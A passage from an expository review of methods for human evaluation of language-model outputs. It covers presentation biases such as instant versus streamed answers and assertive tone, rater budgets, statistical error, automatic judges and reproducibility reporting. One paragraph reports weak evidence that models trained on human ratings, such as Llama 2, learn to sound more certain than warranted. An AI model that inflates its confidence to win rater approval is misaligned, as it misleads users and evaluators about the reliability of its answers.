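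From March 2026, compar:IA sometimes saved money by reusing answers. If a model had recently answered the same opening message, the software randomly either requested a new answer or showed the stored one. New answers took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish, while stored ones appeared in full on their side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

Among votes that picked a winner, showing a stored answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 26 percentage points. Differences in wording don't explain the drop, because 265 texts received such votes in both forms, and the same texts won 57% of them when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. That is a gap of about 200 Elo points.

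Voters could also attach descriptions to their votes. When the same text appeared instantly, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. A stored answer could be out of date, but excluding questions that depend on the date barely changed the penalty. Speed doesn't affect whether a text is correct, so this is a clear bias for anyone measuring the quality of the text.

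The data don't show why stored answers got fewer thumbs-up. Voters may have thought less work had gone into an instant answer, or found a sudden block of text harder to follow. The first explanation might also apply to AI labels, since Chen and colleagues cite work by Rix and colleagues in which beliefs about effort helped explain why consumers value products made by AI less. Contrast with the other answer explains only part of the penalty, because stored answers still got fewer thumbs-up when both answers on the screen were stored, although the drop was about half as large.

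Many of the repeated messages were short questions, such as one about the capital of France, and a single message accounted for 19% of the answers in the analysis, so the penalty might be different for unusual questions. The penalty applied to both short and long answers. It was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend.

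A leaderboard's rankings may be biased if some models' answers appear instantly more often than others'. If 5% of the votes on a model involved stored answers, which appear instantly, and this lowered its win rate in those votes by 26 percentage points, its overall win rate would fall by 1.3 points, or about 9 Elo points for an average model.

Waiting longer for a streamed answer had no detectable effect on votes. To separate waiting time from content, Chen and colleagues used days when a model's provider was unusually busy. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Votes can't capture this effect when both answers are slow, because the delay doesn't favour either one. A leaderboard meant to measure the whole service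 would therefore also need to count follow-up questions or something similar.

### Confident errors

The tone of an answer can make its errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

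Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. According to the researchers, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without a special instruction, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more errors. The effect of tone is a bias because crowdworkers were asked whether the answer was factually correct.

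The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not a fully independent standard, because they knew what they were testing. But they would have had to misjudge confident and cautious answers in different ways to produce this result.

It is less clear that tone biased the ratings of overall quality. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, but the cautious answers also differed in content. The model was instructed to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic, and 24% of these answers were refusals, compared with 3.5% normally. In one example, a model asked for a sloe gin recipe replied that it knew little about the subject and explained ordinary gin instead. Raters had good reason to give that answer a lower score. A fairer test would keep every claim the same and change only how confidently it is worded.

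In a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones for 39% of programming questions, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference partly to the answers' wordy, chatty style. Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive, wordy or flattering rewrites also swayed the language-model judges they tested.

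A model trained on such ratings may learn to sound more certain than it should. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training made Llama 2 more assertive.

### Which remedies work

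Blinding prevents a model's name from influencing raters, but Morabito and colleagues had no group that used an unnamed model, so they couldn't measure how much blinding would help. Tone and delivery can still influence raters who don't know the name. Stored answers lost on compar:IA even though the votes were blind.

Raters' judgements of one criterion can affect their judgements of another even when each has its own question. Hosking and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, and they replaced some answers with the same model's answers to different requests. The replacements should be irrelevant but should not contain more false statements on average. Workers nevertheless reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. This is better evidence of an illusory halo effect than the correlations between criteria in earlier studies, because the researchers changed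 only relevance and judgements of accuracy changed too.

Santhanam and colleagues found that putting each question on its own screen reduced the effect of the reference score from 14 points to 8. But consistency for coherence was only 0.15 when this format was used without a reference, which may be partly chance because each group had only about 19 people.

Worked examples could help raters apply a criterion as intended. Hosking and colleagues recommend them, along with precise instructions and trained raters, but did not test them. Mehri and colleagues cite two studies in which better task descriptions improved annotation quality, but this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of examples. But if the only example with a top score is long and confident, raters may learn to reward length and confidence. Pairs of examples that differ in accuracy but have the same tone should reduce that risk.

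Showing items in random order evens out the effects of position across raters, as randomising left and right does in comparisons. PRISM randomised the order of its questions about priorities, and Chen and colleagues found that a question's position shifted its average score by at most 1.4 points out of 100. That effect is small for a short list of general questions, but it could be larger for long answers, where the first one a person reads may set the standard for the rest.

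Chen and colleagues suggest dealing with differences in delivery by either showing all answers in the same way or recording how each answer appeared and adjusting the scores. Nobody has yet tested either remedy on compar:IA. The site's developers had meant to release stored answers in about 15 pieces, to imitate streaming, but a software fault cut the pauses between pieces short. Repeating the random draw with the intended pauses would show whether a readable pace removes the penalty.

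## Dividing a budget between raters, outputs and expertise

Researchers who have settled on a question and a presentation still have to decide what to spend their money on. They can pay for more raters, more outputs or more expertise, and each reduces a different part of the error in a system's average score:

expected squared error = rater variance / number of raters + output variance / number of outputs + residual variance / number of judgements + bias²

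The intraclass correlation uses the same three variances: lasting differences between raters, differences between outputs, and everything else, such as a rater's reaction to one particular summary. Differences between outputs count as error when estimating a system's average, because the average depends on which articles were in the study, but they are what raters should detect when scoring single summaries. Bias is the error that all the raters share, so adding raters or outputs doesn't reduce it.

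This way of splitting up error is called generalizability theory. It extends classical test theory, which has only one error term. Each source of error, such as raters or outputs, is called a facet. As *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) explains for a survey of teachers, researchers first estimate the variances from existing data, then use a decision study to calculate how much the error would shrink with more raters or more items.

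Suppose rater variance is 0.3, output variance and residual variance are both 1, and the budget covers 300 judgements of one system. Ignoring bias, two ways of spending it compare like this:

| Design | Rater part | Output part | Residual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters all judge the same 100 summaries | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.113 |
| 30 raters judge 10 different summaries each | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

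The first design has nearly seven times the error of the second. With only three raters, the error would not fall below 0.1 however many summaries they rated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found the same pattern with language-model judges. Adding a third judge stabilized rankings more than doubling the number of items did, and with too few judges, no number of items was enough to reach the target reliability.

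The error in comparing systems is usually different from the error in a single system's score. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the formulas for both. Relative error, which applies to comparisons, includes only effects that involve the thing measured, while absolute error, which applies to single scores, also includes effects that don't. If every rater judges every system, a rater's overall severity cancels out of the comparison and counts only towards absolute error. A rater who particularly likes one system's terse style still affects the comparison.

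### Too few raters produce false positives

Individual tastes can make equally good systems look different. Steen and Markert measured this risk by fitting a statistical model to their own ratings of summaries and using it to generate artificial ratings. They made all the systems equally good overall but kept the differences between raters and between articles. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three judgements per summary.

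They then applied two common significance tests that treat every judgement as independent. At the usual 5% level, such a test should find a difference between equally good systems in 5% of studies. With three raters in total, these tests found one in about 40% of studies. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 8%.

Even mild personal preferences can cause this. Suppose raters' preferences for one system over another have a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about a third of a point), and the rest of the difference between two scores has a variance of 2. Three raters each compare the two systems on the same 100 articles. A test that assumes 300 independent comparisons would estimate the error variance at about 0.007, but the actual value is 0.1/3 + 2/300, or 0.04. The test would report a false difference about 40% of the time. With 60 raters making five comparisons each, it would do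 so about 7% of the time.

Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. One is a mixed-effects model that allows for differences between raters and between articles. The other is to divide the study into blocks with no raters or articles in common, average the ratings in each block and treat the averages as the data. Their own experiment had 20 such blocks. Researchers have to plan the blocks in advance, because a crowdsourcing task that lets people judge as many summaries as they like is unlikely to produce them. Neither remedy makes up for having few raters, and even a correct analysis of a study with three raters has little chance of detecting a real difference.

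### One judgement per summary, or several

Most of the studies that Steen and Markert surveyed collected several judgements of each summary. For a fixed number of judgements, this makes each summary's score more precise but the system's score less precise, because repeated judgements reduce only the residual variance, while judging new summaries also reduces the variance between outputs. If both variances are 1 and the number of raters is the same, three judgements of each of 100 summaries give the system's score an error variance of 1/100 + 1/300, or 0.013, excluding the variance between raters. One judgement of each of 300 summaries gives 1/300 + 1/300, or 0.007.

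Steen and Markert confirmed this by drawing smaller studies from their full set of real ratings. For the same number of judgements, studies in which each rater had their own articles came at least as close to the full results as studies with repeated judgements, and usually closer. In simulations they were also better at detecting differences, particularly when there were few judgements. Giving each rater a single article would be the best design, but recruiting and instructing so many people is expensive. Each rater should still judge all the systems' summaries of an article, so that differences in raters' severity cancel out when the systems are compared.

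*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion when using crowdworkers to check explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. For most budgets, one or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. They chose two raters and 90 inputs for each neuron, which cost about 70 cents.

Repeated judgements are still necessary for estimating agreement, since a single judgement can't show whether a low score comes from a bad summary or a harsh rater. Having a second rater score a random tenth of the outputs would provide an estimate without using much of the budget. Repeats are also necessary when the score of a single output matters, for instance if the study will be used to decide which medical answers are safe to show.

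Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 could be the best use of a fixed budget. This differs from the advice to collect one judgement per output because they were comparing models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic people find a comment, whereas Steen and Markert's raters judged the systems directly. A predictive model's score depends on how close it comes to people's answers on each comment, so noise in the average human rating makes every comparison less precise.

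Homan and colleagues also assumed that responses to different items were independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used a dataset in which the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments for toxicity. When their simulation kept the batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The best number of ratings per comment also depended on the measure. It was one for accuracy against the most common label. On another dataset, of chatbot conversations rated for safety, measures that compare the whole spread of answers did best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation.

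How many judgements a study needs in total depends mainly on the size of the difference. For forced choices, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a rule that corresponds to a 90% chance of detection:

number of judgements = 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

In the paper's example, a pilot study of 50 judgements gives a win rate of 56%, which would take about 731 judgements to detect. But the pilot's standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true win rate could be 53%, which would take about 2,900 judgements, or 63%, which would take about 160. This makes the pilot a poor guide to the budget, as with the cost estimates that Popp and colleagues based on five people per method. It is safer to calculate the number of judgements from the difference that would matter in practice. If the budget is too small for that number, the paper recommends calling the comparison underpowered, since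 failing to find a difference doesn't show that the systems are equal.

### Crowdworkers or experts

Adding raters from the same pool does not reduce their shared bias, but hiring from a different pool might. Suppose a crowdworker's judgement costs 1 and has a bias of 0.4 points and a variance of 1.0, while an expert's costs 10 and has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.49. If each judgement comes from a different rater and concerns a different output, the mean squared error of the average judgement is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of judgements.

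| Budget | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 + 1.0/10 = 0.26 | 0.01 + 0.49/1 = 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.16 + 1.0/100 = 0.17 | 0.01 + 0.49/10 = 0.059 |
| Unlimited | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Crowdworkers are the better choice with a small budget, because a single expert's ratings are too noisy. Crowdworkers and experts have equal error at a budget of 26. Above that, adding more crowdworkers makes little difference, since most of the remaining error is bias.

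The break-even point depends heavily on how much more experts cost. A tenfold difference is plausible for doctors or lawyers, but LongEval's freelance writers earned only about a third more per hour than SummEval's crowdworkers. If experts cost only a third more and were as accurate as in this example, they would be the better choice at any budget.

These errors are for one system's score. When two systems are compared, a bias that raises both scores by 0.4 cancels out, so only the variance matters, and crowdworkers provide nearly five times as much information for the same money. If one system is truly 0.3 points better than another and the budget is 100 per system, the worse system would score higher in about 2% of crowd studies and about 17% of expert studies.

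A bias towards one system's style does not cancel. Suppose the plainer system is 0.3 points better, but crowdworkers give the more polished one an extra 0.4 points and experts give it an extra 0.1. The chance of picking the wrong winner is then:

| Budget per system | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 42% |
| 100 | 76% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2% |

If crowdworkers prefer the worse system because of its style, paying for more of their ratings makes the wrong result look more certain, and significance tests would not reveal the error. Before choosing crowdworkers for a comparison, it is therefore more useful to know whether they favour one system's style than whether they score too high in general.

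### When an automatic judge beats a small human study

An automatic judge may be biased, but it can score thousands of outputs cheaply, so its average score hardly varies. If its bias were 0.3 points in the first example, its squared error would be 0.09. It would be more accurate than any number of crowdworkers and slightly more accurate than six experts, but not more accurate than seven.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used crowdworkers' and researchers' ratings of 261 machine translation systems to estimate how often different methods pick the worse of two systems. BERTScore, which automatically compares a translation with a reference translation, did so for about 9% of pairs. A human study needed about 600 judgements per system to do as well.

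Perfect raters, who give each translation the average score people would give it, would have needed about 300 judgements. So roughly half the variance in the human scores came from the raters and half from differences between translations. Even perfect raters would need at least 10,000 judgements to reliably detect a one-point difference on the 100-point scale. This is a serious limit because the top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were within three points of each other.

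The result does not carry over to every task. On SummEval's news summaries, BERTScore picked the wrong system in about 34% of pairs, and the best measure tested was wrong in about 29%. Wei and Jia also assume that human ratings are unbiased. If crowdworkers prefer fluent translations to accurate ones, the human study and the estimate of the automatic measure's accuracy are both based on the wrong standard. Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional linguists score translations differently from crowdworkers, partly because they notice more.

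Steen and Markert, like Wei and Jia, consider whole systems. For judgements of single items, Resnick and colleagues measure an automatic judge by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest human panel that does better. They score the judge against one human rater at a time and average the results, then do the same for panels of one, two, three or more people. In their illustration, the judge scores higher than one person and slightly lower than two, so its rater equivalence is 1.96.

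Suppose each rater's scores have a reliability of 0.50. One rater's scores will correlate at 0.50 with another rater's, while the average of two raters will correlate with another rater's scores at 0.58, and the average of three at 0.61. An automatic judge whose scores correlate at 0.60 with a single rater's therefore agrees with that rater more closely than the average of two raters does, but less closely than the average of three. If the goal is agreement with people, a researcher who planned to use two raters per output could use the judge instead.

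Resnick and colleagues warn that combining a panel's judgements poorly makes the panel look worse and so inflates the judge's rater equivalence. A judge that shares the raters' biases also gets a high rater equivalence, because the raters are the standard. When a question has a right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend finding it for at least some items, for instance from biopsy results when the judge reads medical scans.

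### Letting experts check a sample

Researchers don't have to choose a single kind of judge. They can have a cheap judge score every output and an expert score a random sample of them, then use the sample to correct the cheap scores:

corrected average = cheap average over all outputs + average of (expert score − cheap score) on the sample

Suppose an automatic judge scores 1,000 summaries and experts score 100 of them. If the experts' scores have a variance of 1.0, their average has an error variance of 0.010. Adding the average gap between expert and automatic scores on those 100 summaries to the automatic judge's overall average gives a corrected average. If the gap has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to the automatic score, the corrected average has an error variance of about 0.003, roughly what 300 expert judgements would give without the automatic judge. The correction also replaces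 the automatic judge's bias with the experts' bias, which should be smaller.

The gain shrinks as the gap becomes less predictable. The sample has to be random, or the analysis has to allow for how the researchers chose it, because outputs picked for looking suspicious would exaggerate the gap. Each system also needs its own sample, because if the automatic judge favours one system's style, a single correction for all systems would leave that advantage in place.

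Some studies concentrate raters' time on the hardest material. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, has two people judge every response to one class of questions, but only a 25% sample from a second class and a 15% sample from a third. For twelve systems, this comes to 14,400 judgements, or about 576 hours of work. The plan fixes the budget for human judgement before the set of questions is final and cuts the numbers to fit. It also lists savings in order, such as asking each question twice instead of three times, which together would reduce the work to about 360 hours.

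### What a study has to report

Steen and Markert point out that a study with 100 summaries and three judgements of each could have had three raters or 300. The false-positive rate depends on the number of raters, but only 26 of the 95 studies in their survey described their design in full, including just 6 of the 49 crowdsourced studies.

ReproHum, a project in which research groups in several countries repeat published human evaluations, had to change its plans because of such gaps. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, started with 116 papers that looked affordable to repeat. Fewer than 5% had enough public information for this. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers and the type of participant in 37. Only 39% of the papers' authors replied to requests for details, and many of those no longer had the files.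 In the end, 13% of the papers were usable. The project chose six experiments, but five had errors that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating. It then decided to standardise experiments, correct them where necessary and run each one twice.

The later repetitions show that scores are harder to reproduce than rankings. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) includes an experiment in which two raters scored the fluency of computer-written scientific definitions from 1 to 4. The best system scored 3.71 in the original study and 3.12 and 3.02 in the repetitions, but the three systems ranked in the same order in all three studies. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when the instructions are the same.

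System rankings can also be unreliable. An experiment on meeting summaries, with four raters and ten summaries per system, was repeated twice. The system scores from one repetition correlated with the original scores at 0.99, and those from the other at 0.01. Human-written summaries scored 4.70 out of 5 in the original and 4.60 in one repetition, but 2.40 in the other. With only one repetition, the original results could have appeared either highly reproducible or not reproducible at all.

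*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 experiments by how much systems' scores varied between the original and its repeat runs, as a percentage of the average score. The variation was below 23% in all but one of the experiments with at least seven raters, and ranged from 3% to 150% in those with fewer. The largest variation came from an experiment in which two raters counted repetitions in texts, which suggests that careful counting is hard to reproduce.

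Variation averaged 16% when raters compared outputs and 23% when they scored them directly, and Belz and colleagues see a slight advantage for comparisons. But that advantage depends on two experiments with direct scores, which had two and four raters. Without them, the average for direct scores falls to about 15%. The median is also lower for direct scores, at 18% compared with 20% for comparisons. These results support using more raters much more clearly than they support either format.

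To make a study repeatable, researchers need to publish at least the following:

- How many raters took part, how the researchers recruited, trained and paid them, and which ones they excluded and why.
- Which rater judged which outputs, and in what order.
- The exact question, instructions and screen layout. The name of the criterion is not enough, since *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of 284 papers on long generated texts, found that criteria vary widely between studies. One experiment that ReproHum repeated asked about "readability" but defined it as correct grammar and clear language.
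- The outputs themselves, along with any source text the raters saw.
- Every individual judgement, with an anonymous code for the rater.
- The calculation that turns judgements into scores. Two teams recalculated one original study's results from its raw data, and neither got the published figures or the same figures as the other.

ReproHum records such details on a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. The raters' codes are particularly useful and cost nothing to publish. Other researchers can use them to check whether a result depends on one or two people and, if some raters judged the same outputs, to estimate the variances needed to plan the next study.
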